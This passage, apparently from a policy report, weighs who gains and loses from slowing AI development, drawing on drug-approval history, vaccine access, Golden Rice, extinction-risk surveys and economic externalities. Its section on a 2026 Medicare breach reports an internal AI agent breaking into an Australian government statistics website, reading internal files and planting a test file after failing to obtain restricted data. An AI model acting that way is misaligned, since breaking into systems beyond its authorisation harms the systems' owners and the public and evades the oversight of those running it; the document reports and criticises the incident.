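Most of the people who would miss a cure ten years from now are not gravely ill today. Many of those who will die of cancer in 2037 have no symptoms yet, and some of them probably favour a slowdown. Each healthy person has only a small chance of dying in the critical year, but there are billions of healthy people, and the formula estimates the sum of everyone's chances. A slowdown would therefore harm both people who are sick today and healthy people who don't know they will need the cure.

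### What slow approval has cost

Drug approval offers the nearest evidence on what delay costs, because researchers can study what happened when a real treatment came late or early.

Critics of the FDA often cite beta-blockers, drugs that reduce the strain on the heart. In the 1970s, British doctors used several that Americans could not get. William Wardell, a pharmacologist who compared the two countries, estimated that one of them, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. His figure was a projection, but a later trial supported the idea that beta-blockers could save lives. In the Norwegian trial, published in 1981, researchers randomly assigned 1,884 heart attack survivors to take either a beta-blocker called timolol or a placebo, and followed them for up to 33 months. Ninety-eight people died in the timolol group, compared with 152 in the placebo group. The FDA approved timolol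 for such patients later that year.

If timolol or something like it could have reached American patients several years earlier, tens of thousands of people probably died because of the delay. The critics were right about this family of drugs, but practolol, the one in Wardell's estimate, turned out to damage some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

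Another group of heart drugs was approved too soon, and patients died as a result. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their heartbeat is irregular. Encainide and flecainide make the heartbeat more regular, and doctors prescribed them to prevent these deaths. The FDA had approved both drugs in the mid-1980s, before anyone had shown that they kept such patients alive. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, researchers then randomly assigned 1,498 people who had survived a heart attack to one of the drugs or to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

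*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), by Tomas Philipson and colleagues, compares the benefits and harms of faster drug approval under a 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. The economists compared approval times before and after the law, estimated what the earlier sales were worth to patients and companies, and converted that value into years of life. They estimated a gain of 140,000 to 310,000 years. To be cautious about the harm, they attributed to the law the damage done by drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, and estimated a loss of at most 56,000 years.

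This is good evidence that the FDA used to be too slow, though the years of life gained were estimated by converting from money, not by counting survivors. It is weaker evidence for relaxing safety rules, because the law sped up approval mainly by paying for more reviewers, and companies still had to show that their drugs worked. The equivalent for AI would be hiring more people to test new models, which could shorten safety checks without making them easier to pass.

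Vaccines show how much harm delay can do. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) modelled the Covid-19 pandemic in 185 countries with and without vaccines. They estimated that vaccination prevented 19.8 million deaths in its first year, an average of more than 50,000 a day. Delaying the whole campaign by even a few weeks would have led to many more deaths.

Haste has also hurt people. In April 1955, the US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine within hours of the announcement that a huge trial had succeeded. Some batches from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. The vaccine worked, and waiting another year would have left many more children paralysed. But a few more weeks spent checking the factories might have prevented most of the harm from the bad batches, and so short a delay would have done little harm.

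In all these cases, officials or companies could withdraw the product when they discovered the harm. That made it safer to approve products early and learn from mistakes than it would be with a superintelligence, which people might not be able to withdraw.

### Trials and factories

A slowdown can harm patients even when new drugs spend years in clinical trials, although people who think the harm is small often point to those trials. Suppose a drug takes one year to design and six years to test. If a slowdown postpones the design by a year, patients get the drug a year later, just as they would if the trials took six weeks.

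Trials can continue at the same rate through a delay in drug discovery only if there is a queue of drugs to test. Suppose hospitals can test 100 new drugs a year and 300 are waiting. If AI companies produce no new candidates for a year, hospitals can still test 100 drugs from the queue. Patients lose only to the extent that the missing drugs would have been better than those in the queue. Javorsky's claim that laboratories are short of money and equipment, not ideas, implies that much of medicine has such a queue.

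A shortage of factories can have the same effect. If factories can make enough of a new treatment for only a tenth of patients, another discovery won't help the rest. A government could use a slowdown to build factories and train nurses so that later treatments reach people faster. It could also do both without a slowdown, so these measures reduce the harm of delay only if the slowdown makes them more likely.

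Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within about two days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but Americans outside the trials couldn't get it until December. A superintelligence that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved about two days. Most of the remaining eleven months went to testing the vaccine and preparing to make it in large quantities.

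AI might also speed up drug testing and production. It could predict which drugs will prove toxic before anyone takes them, find suitable patients for trials, or plan production more efficiently. If it does, a slowdown would postpone these improvements as well, and more of the delay would reach patients. But Bostrom thinks even AI close to human level is unlikely to cut worldwide death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass long trials and then reach many people.

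Trials also affect who loses from a slowdown, because they push the cure further away. If AI could design a cure in one year and patients could have it immediately, a one-year slowdown would reduce the chance of living to get it by 21 percentage points for the patient with a two-year median survival. With six years of trials, the loss would be only 2.6 points, because this patient would have just a 9% chance of living long enough even without a slowdown. Cutting the trials from six years to one would raise that chance to 50%, a far larger gain than faster AI could bring, as long as researchers could still tell a cure from a drug like encainide.

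## Whether the global poor would lose from a slowdown

Patients in Boston can usually get a new drug within months of its approval, while patients in Malawi may wait another ten years, for reasons that have little to do with how fast scientists work. How much a slowdown would hurt the global poor therefore depends on why new technology reaches them late. A delay in research might harm them as much as it harms the rich, or much less.

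### Why the poor might lose most

The average age at death in sub-Saharan Africa is below 40, so a treatment that prevents a death there often adds decades of life. Extra money also does more good for people who have little. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, which would make a dollar worth fifty times as much to someone who lives on $1,000 a year as to someone who lives on $50,000.

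Expertise is also scarce in poor countries. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 doctors per 10,000 people in 2019, compared with a global average of 16.7, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. An AI system that gave a nurse some of a specialist's knowledge might help far more in a clinic with no doctor than in a Boston hospital.

Poor people also need some medicines that nobody has invented yet. Cheap remedies already exist for many of the diseases that kill African children, but the only licensed tuberculosis vaccine dates from 1921 and protects adults poorly. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, nearly all of them in low- and middle-income countries. Drug companies have little reason to spend much on patients who can't pay. If AI made research much cheaper, it might help these patients more than it helps people with heart disease, which already attracts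 plenty of research money.

The World Bank claimed in its August 2026 report that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. Indermit Gill, the bank's chief economist, calls AI a lifeline and urges these countries to hurry. In the foreword he advises them to "leave it to the rich world to agonize" over whether AI will doom humanity. That is odd advice, since such a catastrophe would kill people in poor countries too, but opponents of a slowdown could quote him with some justification. Whether his claim supports them depends on which kinds of AI he means.

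### A decade instead of a century

A country that lacks doctors, teachers and farming advisers can take generations to train them. The bank's economists think AI could bring some of that expertise to people much sooner, often through phones they already own.

Their growth estimates are far more modest. In the most optimistic scenario, AI raises developing countries' potential growth, the rate their economies can sustain, from 4.1% to 4.9% a year during the 2020s. After ten years at the higher rate, those economies would be about 8% larger than otherwise. They would have to grow by nearly 50% a year to fit a century of growth at 4.1% into a decade.

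Rich countries would gain more, with growth rising from 1.2% to 3.6%, largely because they use AI more. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to income, so that a 1% raise is worth the same to everyone, the average person in a low- or middle-income country would gain a third as much from AI as the average person in a rich one. Low- and middle-income countries would still get more than half of the total benefit, because they have 6.8 billion people and rich countries have about 1.5 billion. These are averages for whole economies, and the poorest people in them might gain more or less.

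Most of the World Bank's examples are simple tools. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts saved some farmers as much as $560. Kenya's courts used an algorithm to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators. In Bangladesh, AI analysis of eye images let clinics screen nearly 40% more patients a day for a complication of diabetes. All of these are predictive systems, which forecast or classify rather than hold conversations. Gill says in the bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers".

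### What a slowdown would leave in place

The bank puts much of its hope in what it calls small AI, meaning cheap tools for places with poor connections and little computing power. It describes five:

| Tool | What it does | How it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nuru | Diagnoses crop disease from a photo of a leaf | Small model on a phone, offline |
| Cough Against TB | Screens for tuberculosis from the sound of a cough | Small model on a phone, offline |
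| PROMPTS | Answers mothers' questions in Swahili by text | Adapted version of Meta's Llama model, on its own server |
| Rori | Teaches mathematics by text message | Large model in a data centre |
| Ask Viamo Anything | Answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call | Large model in a data centre |

Some of the results are impressive. In a randomised trial in Ghana, pupils who used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained roughly an extra year of learning, for about $5 per pupil. Nuru diagnosed diseased leaves more accurately than agricultural advisers did. Cough Against TB flagged nine out of ten people who had tuberculosis, although that figure doesn't show how many healthy people it also flagged.

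Halting the training of new frontier models would leave all five tools working, since they run on existing models. They would be lost only if the slowdown also covered existing AI.

Poor people would lose some future improvements, however, because small models are usually derived from large ones. In 2022, the smallest model that could roughly match the first version of ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion could do it, and a model that size can run on a phone. Over the same period, the price of processing a million tokens, or fragments of text, at that level of ability fell from about $20 to seven cents. A cheap phone in Kenya may therefore be able to do what frontier models of the late 2020s can do, some years after they are released. If companies train those models later, the phone may get their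 abilities later too.

The delay could still be shorter for Kenyans than for the companies' richest customers. Researchers could keep shrinking today's models during a pause in frontier training, and it would take years to bring all of those models' useful abilities to cheap phones. Poor users could keep benefiting during those years even if frontier models did not improve.

The global poor might feel the lack of newer frontier models sooner in language than in other areas. Even the largest models do much worse in African languages than in English, but the newest models are improving in some of these languages, including the 13 official languages of Mali. A slowdown could delay that progress unless researchers compensated by collecting more recordings and text from local speakers.

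There is little evidence that any of these tools improve lives at scale, so it is hard to estimate what the poor would lose from slower AI. The World Bank cites a review of 9,762 studies of AI in health care. Only 17 tested a tool for front-line health workers in a poor setting and measured its effect on patients' health, the quality of care or efficiency. In a Kenyan trial, an AI business adviser helped only owners whose businesses were already doing well.

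### Electricity, phones and reading

Many people can't use the AI that already exists. In low-income countries, fewer than half of people have electricity and only about a quarter have internet access. About 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa are offline, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. Nearly nine in ten of the region's ten-year-olds can't read a simple text, so a chatbot that teaches in writing won't help them much.

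Lack of money is a large part of why many poor people can't easily use AI. Of the 3.4 billion people worldwide who don't use mobile internet, about 3.1 billion live within range of a signal, but many can't afford the service or a device. In many countries the state requires electricity companies to sell power to rural households for less than it costs to supply. The companies limit their losses by rationing power, so the villages that might gain most from AI get it for only part of the day.

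Google Health ran into such problems when it moved an AI eye-screening tool from the laboratory to clinics. The tool rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs because the lighting differed from that in its training images. Uploads that had taken seconds in the laboratory took more than a minute, and one clinic lost its internet connection for two hours. Better AI would have solved only part of this. An improved model might have handled the lighting, and one that ran on the clinic's own computer would not have needed the internet, but neither would work during a power cut.

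AI has spread quickly by historical standards. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach poorer countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But the poorest countries are far behind. By April 2025 nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) puts low-income countries' share of all ChatGPT use below 1%.

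The bank's forecasts offer some evidence that adoption matters more than invention, and therefore that a frontier slowdown would do limited harm. In its scenario of rapid technical progress, the share of jobs in developing countries that AI could affect quadruples by 2035. In its scenario of rapid adoption, the share of people who use AI grows nearly twentyfold. But the two numbers measure different things, and a twentyfold rise is easier when few people use AI to begin with. Better technology can also speed adoption. For example, an AI that speaks fluent Hausa over a basic phone might attract millions of people who can't read.

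### How long the poor have waited

Access lag is the time between when a treatment or technology first exists and when a given group can use it. HIV drugs are a notorious example. In 1996 doctors showed that combinations of three drugs could turn HIV from an almost always fatal infection into a chronic illness. The US death rate from AIDS fell by almost half the following year.

The drugs cost more than $10,000 a year per patient, which nearly all Africans could not afford. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered generic versions for $350. Donors then began to pay for treatment on a large scale, through the Global Fund from 2002 and the American programme PEPFAR from 2003. Even so, only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking the drugs at the end of 2003, or 2% of those who needed them. By the end of 2010 about five million people were taking them, roughly half of those eligible.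 The access lag, measured to that point, was about 14 years, and millions of people died during it.

Covid-19 vaccines reached poor countries faster. Britain began vaccinating on December 8, 2020, and Ghana received the first shipment from COVAX, an international vaccine-sharing scheme, eleven weeks later. But rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and India, which was supposed to make many of COVAX's doses, held back exports for most of 2021 while it fought its own epidemic. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with about one in ten in low-income countries. Low-income countries reached one in five in the summer of 2022, more than a year after high-income countries had.

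Oliver Watson and colleagues, who estimated how many deaths the vaccines prevented, also estimated this lag's effect on deaths. They calculated that the vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries if every one of those countries had reached COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of its people by the end of 2021.

The lag can be much shorter when donors and manufacturers plan ahead. In June 2025 the FDA approved lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection for six months. The first doses arrived in Eswatini and Zambia five months later, in November, though supplies were small and manufacturers did not expect to sell cheap generic versions until 2027.

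### When a year's delay costs the poor a year

A simple sum gives the effect of a slowdown on people who get technology late:

> extra wait for the poor = delay in invention + change in access lag

A year's delay in invention delays poor people's access by a full year only if the lag between invention and access stays the same. In one hypothetical case, AI helps scientists create a better tuberculosis vaccine in 2032, and companies and donors then need eight years to agree on prices, build factories and organise vaccination, whenever they start. Inventing the vaccine a year later would delay access from 2040 to 2041. In another, AI companies produce an excellent diagnostic assistant in 2032, but it needs reliable electricity and internet access, which rural clinics won't have until 2040. Those clinics could still start using the assistant in 2040 if it were invented a year later.

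| | Year of invention | Access lag | Year it reaches the poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, no slowdown | 2032 | 8 years | 2040 |
| Vaccine, one-year slowdown | 2033 | 8 years | 2041 |
| Diagnostic assistant, no slowdown | 2032 | 8 years | 2040 |
| Diagnostic assistant, one-year slowdown | 2033 | 7 years | 2040 |

If the vaccine would save 500,000 people a year, a one-year slowdown leads to 500,000 more deaths. Neither the eight-year wait for the vaccine nor long clinical trials reduce that loss. Rural patients lose nothing from the delay to the diagnostic assistant, because they wouldn't have had the electricity to use it that year anyway.

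Real cases mix the two, but the long wait for HIV drugs looks more like the vaccine example. Activists demanded treatment for Africans because they had seen it work in rich countries, and Cipla could copy the drugs only once they existed. If researchers had found the drug combination a year later, much of the campaign and the price cuts would probably have come later. It is safest to assume that when a medicine is delayed, the poor get it later by most of that delay. The effect is probably much smaller for AI services that depend on power and internet connections.

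The access lag could also grow. If a slowdown made rich countries poorer than they would have been, they might give less aid, and poor countries might have less to spend on clinics. AI might also help engineers bring electricity to villages sooner, in which case a slowdown would push back the diagnostic assistant's 2040 date. These effects are hard to measure, but they all count against a slowdown, so the "nothing" in the second example is a best case.

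### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is the best-known case of caution that supposedly harmed the poor. In 2000, Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and colleagues announced that they had engineered rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A can blind children and make infections deadlier. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the rice, and its supporters accused them of letting poor children die for the sake of well-fed Europeans' fears. People who favour an AI slowdown now face much the same accusation.

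In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated what the delay had cost India. They treated approval as a decision that a government can make now or put off, but can't fully reverse. Waiting sacrifices health benefits but gives the government time to learn whether the feared harms are real. A rational government should therefore approve the rice only when the benefits exceed the costs by enough to make up for losing the chance to learn more.

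Wesseler and Zilberman calculated from their estimate of the benefits that the government would have had to put the costs at $199 million a year or more, for about a decade, to justify holding off. They took this figure as a measure of the opposition's power. They also estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of life to the delay over the same decade.

That is about 140,000 years of life per year of delay, which is cautious compared with earlier work. Alexander Stein and colleagues (2006) estimated that Golden Rice could save India between 200,000 and 1.4 million years of healthy life annually, depending on how many people ate the rice and how much vitamin A they got from it.

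The larger problem is that Wesseler and Zilberman assumed India could have had the rice in the early 2000s. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming in poor countries, argued in 2016 that Golden Rice was late mainly because it wasn't ready. The original version contained too little beta-carotene, and a much richer one appeared only in 2005. The line that breeders then chose for development yielded less than ordinary rice. When Indian scientists bred it into Swarna, a popular local variety, the plants were stunted and had pale leaves. The developers began seeking regulatory approval for a different line only in about 2016. If Stone and Glover are right, the breeders would have needed more years even without the opposition that Wesseler and Zilberman blamed for the delay.

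Supporters of the rice reply that the opposition also slowed the breeding. Strict rules made field trials slow and expensive, and in 2013 protesters tore up a trial plot in the Philippines. This is a fair point, but it doesn't justify the estimate, since nobody knows how much sooner the breeders would have succeeded with looser rules.

The health benefits of Golden Rice are also in doubt. Early trials suggested that vitamin A supplements cut deaths among young children by about a quarter. A trial of a million children in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, published in 2013, found a fall of only 4%, which could have been due to chance. Critics of the trial suspected that many children never got their capsules. If the smaller effect is correct, Golden Rice would have saved far fewer lives than its supporters thought.

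The case still offers some support to critics of an AI slowdown. The rice's owners had agreed to let small farmers in poor countries grow it without a licence fee, so those farmers might have gained access soon after approval. Once a good variety existed, the poor would have borne almost all the harm from each year of unnecessary delay. The concern is still current, since the Philippines approved the rice for cultivation in 2021 and a court revoked the permit in April 2024.

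But Wesseler and Zilberman's method would support caution more strongly for AI than for rice. In their model, waiting is worth more when a mistake is harder to undo and when people are likely to learn something during the delay. Releasing a superintelligence may be impossible to undo, unlike planting a new rice variety, which farmers can usually stop doing if it disappoints them.

### India, China and their poor

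In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown just as the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes India and China, were meeting in New Delhi. Their declaration called for safety, international cooperation and access to AI, and promised to teach digital skills. MK (2026) points out in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* that they proposed no restraint on frontier development. They may not have deliberately rejected the idea, since diplomats usually settle most of such a text in advance. But the omission fits India's earlier priorities. Britain had called the first global AI summit, in 2023, the AI Safety Summit, while India called the one it hosted in February 2026 the AI Impact Summit.

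MK thinks India should support a temporary pause that outsiders can verify, as long as American and Chinese companies don't use it to protect their lead. The pause would include independent evaluators inside the companies and agreed levels of AI ability that would trigger more testing or a halt.

Other Indian commentators also take the danger seriously. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect that the executives' motives are selfish but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. The Business Standard column *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026) argues that India can't be a bystander to superintelligence. *The door is open* (2026), published in the Hindustan Times, calls on the government to use the chance to shape AI safety.

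Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) argue that because India isn't pushing the frontier, its more immediate concerns are spreading AI widely and managing the consequences. Amitabh Kant, a former head of the government's policy institute, similarly says in Open Magazine's *Why Amitabh Kant says India doesn't need to win the AI Race* that he would rather India use AI to improve health care, education and manufacturing than build the biggest models. If he and the analysts are right, a pause in frontier training would hurt most Indians less than a failure to spread the AI that already exists.

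At the BRICS summit, China's president, Xi Jinping, proposed cooperation on open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. China had been making a similar case since at least July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI.

China's government has strategic reasons to take this position. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, and the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. A slowdown that applied only to American companies would help Chinese ones catch up, while one that held every company at its current level would keep them behind. Open models also spread Chinese technology and influence.

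Poor people in other countries may still benefit from this strategy. The World Bank lists China's DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen among the models that developing countries can adapt to their own languages and needs. But it also notes that the open share of notable new models fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025. This makes the design of a slowdown especially important for poor countries. Governments might restrict open models because users can remove their safeguards, and local developers would then lose cheap models on which to build their own tools. A cap on training the largest models would do these developers less immediate harm.

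A government can also invoke its poor when it has other goals. India may want its own frontier model for security or prestige, and those can be good reasons. But a farmer in Telangana gains from an accurate weather forecast whether the model behind it is Indian, Chinese or American. Officials who oppose a slowdown on the farmer's behalf should be able to name what it would delay for the farmer, and those who support one should be able to show that it wouldn't affect the forecast.

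## Who is endangered when AI is developed faster

When a company rushes an AI system and it goes badly wrong, the victims may include people who have never used it. Speed is dangerous mainly because developers have less time to find and fix faults before a system is powerful enough for them to matter, and because a company that fears its rivals has a reason to cut its tests short. Extinction would kill everyone, but lesser disasters would hurt some people far more than others, often the same people who lose most from delay.

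### Years of life at stake

Extinction would not take the same amount of life from everybody. These are rough figures, in line with UN estimates, for how many more years people can expect to live today:

| Age | France | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 83 | 64 |
| 20 | 64 | 47 |
| 40 | 44 | 30 |
| 65 | 22 | 13 |
| 80 | 11 | 6 |

A French newborn would lose more than seven times as many years of life as a French 80-year-old. People under 25 make up about 40% of the world's population but have more than half of the total years that people now alive can expect to live.

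Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. A French person has more years to lose than a Kenyan of the same age, but Kenyans are much younger on average. Bostrom says this narrows the gap when one averages the remaining years of everyone in each country, but that rich countries stay ahead. He counts their lead among the reasons why the poor have less to lose from an early launch.

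The figures for France and Kenya don't support Bostrom's claim. The median French person is about 42 and can expect another 42 years, while the median Kenyan is about 20 and can expect another 47. Averaged over all ages, remaining life expectancy is about the same in both countries, at a little over 40 years. The average is higher in Bangladesh, which is poor but has a fairly high life expectancy, than in Germany or Japan. Bostrom's claim is stronger within a single country, where poor people usually die younger than rich ones.

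His other reason is that the poor have harder lives. But the elderly hospital patients would give up very little of their remaining time for better health, which is a reason to be wary of assuming that people in hard circumstances have little to lose.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

Published estimates of the danger differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The lowest in the table below come from a 2022 tournament that included superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about world events, as Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results of a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a treaty, quotes Amodei and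 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The two highest figures appear in an essay by the mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

| Who | What they estimated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts in the same tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
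| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | AI turns out catastrophic | 20% |
| Dario Amodei | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Extinction, with no date given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

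Some of this spread comes from differences between the questions. Extinction is a narrower outcome than catastrophe, and three years is much shorter than the rest of the century. The way a question is asked can also change people's answers. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction, the median answer fell from 5% to one in 15 million after they rephrased the question and gave examples of rare events for comparison.

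Who chooses to answer can also skew a survey. At a public event at Harvard about the dangers of AI, the audience's mean answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. People who go to such an event are probably more worried than most, though the organisers had also changed the wording slightly, and AI had advanced since the survey. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, expert surveys may also attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

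Superforecasters have underestimated AI before, so they may not be the safest guide. In the 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Someone who expects slow progress will naturally see little danger this century.

The two groups disagree about whether AI could kill everyone, but they agree much more about smaller disasters. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, so most of these forecasters expect AI to do serious harm.

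None of these figures shows how much of the risk comes from haste. Williams at least gives his estimate for a scenario with no slowdown, but a reader would also need his estimate for a scenario with a slowdown to compare the two.

### Disasters short of extinction

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries who would suffer from 24 kinds of AI risk and who should prevent them. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

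For every risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur within five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts first assumed that governments and companies would carry on as they are, and then that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions. These are some of the average estimates for a catastrophe by 2030:

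| Risk | Carrying on as now | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or hacking | 22% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe AI | 17% | 7% |
| AI that pursues the wrong goals | 17% | 9% |

The row on competition is the most relevant to the speed of AI development. The experts thought precautions would cut this risk by more than half, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask them to compare faster and slower development, and precautions can be taken without slowing development.

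The percentages are also easy to misread. A 22% chance of catastrophe is not a 22% chance of a million deaths, because a disaster can be very costly without killing nearly that many people. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage and killed fewer than 2,000. The categories overlap, so their percentages cannot be added together. The experts specialise in AI risk, some volunteered for the study, and 79% were from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such specialists tend to give higher estimates than people with a record of good forecasting.

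The study rated each group's vulnerability on a five-point scale. AI users and the general public scored 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, developers typically scored 3 or 4, and the companies that supply computing power and data scored 2 for most risks. For responsibility, however, the public scored only 2 or 3, while developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments and other regulators scored 4 or 5 for most.

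Some members of the general public would be in more danger than others, depending on the disaster. Covid-19 mostly killed old people, but the 1918 influenza also killed many healthy young adults, and an engineered disease could follow either pattern. Poor countries waited longest for Covid-19 vaccines and would probably wait longest in another pandemic.

Cyberattacks can endanger people who are already ill. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and one of them later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. Nobody has linked this attack to AI, but AI that made such attacks easier would threaten similar patients.

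Sudden job losses would be worst for people without savings or state support. Fewer than one in five unemployed people worldwide receive unemployment benefits, and most recipients live in richer countries. Poor countries might have more time to prepare because they use AI less. The experts rated farming, for example, as less vulnerable than finance. But a worker in Manila who handles calls for an American bank could lose her job as soon as the bank adopts AI, even if the Philippines adopts it slowly.

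### The Medicare breach

A 2026 incident in Australia shows how AI can affect people who are not its customers. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. On June 19, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

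The agent read parts of the site's internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after going back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company told the Australian government on September 10, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff first noticed the email a day and a half later.

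The harm appears to have been slight. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said the agent had reached only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. He called the impact "relatively minor" but the delay in reporting the breach "utterly unacceptable". Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

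The breach, in which an agent went too far in looking for spending data, is evidence that companies can run agents faster than they can check them. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to discover what its agent had done and another four to tell the people who ran the website. If the agent had damaged a hospital's records, doctors might have relied on the damaged records during those weeks. The breach doesn't prove that AI poses an extinction risk, because this agent was very far from one that could kill everybody.

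The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A rule that governed only the release of models to customers would therefore not have prevented the breach. Australians also could not have avoided the risk by refusing to use OpenAI's products.

### Why companies carry so little of the risk

Economists call a harm that falls on people outside a transaction an external cost. A factory that pollutes a river saves money on waste disposal but harms the health of people downstream. Similarly, an AI company that releases a system too early benefits while putting other people at risk.

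Suppose a company worth $100 billion can earn an extra $5 billion by skipping the last tests and releasing a model three months early. Skipping them adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost the world $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 billion. But shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $1 billion. They therefore expect to gain $4 billion from a decision whose expected cost to everyone else is about twice the company's extra earnings.

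Insurance and lawsuits would not make AI companies bear the full loss from a catastrophe. No insurer could pay a trillion-dollar claim, and a court could only take what the company had. If a million people died, money could not compensate them, and after extinction nobody would be left to bring a claim. Executives have a personal reason to be careful, since they and their families would die too, but each bears only a tiny share of a loss that falls on eight billion people.

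Saeri and colleagues describe the result as moral hazard, where people take more risk because others would bear the consequences. A developer that slows down to make its models safer falls behind its rivals, while most of the benefit goes to the public.

A good objection to this argument is that new technology has external benefits as well as external costs. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations and that consumers received nearly all the rest. If AI is similar, companies may have too little reason to hurry, because they would receive only a small part of the value of a cure for a disease, for example.

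The objection is weaker when companies race one another. If two companies are about to release similar models, the one that releases three months earlier may win billions of dollars of business from the other, while the public only gets such a model three months sooner. A company may therefore keep much of the gain from being first, even if it keeps little of the total value of AI, and the rush to be first leads companies to skip tests.

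### The Faust parameter

People differ greatly in how much danger they would accept for AI's potential benefits. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He thought his own might be as high as 2%.

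Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the extinction risk above which a person would want AI development to stop. Aaronson used it for the risk he would accept in exchange for knowledge, such as the correct theory of quantum gravity. Someone with cancer might accept a higher risk for a cure, and someone with little interest in physics might accept none for the knowledge Aaronson wanted.

One reader of Häggström's newsletter would accept a 1% risk for the gains from superintelligence and would seriously consider 20%. The newsletter Faster, Please! describes an economic model in which people as cautious as research suggests would accept a risk of less than one in 100,000. The 20% figure is more than 20,000 times as high as that limit.

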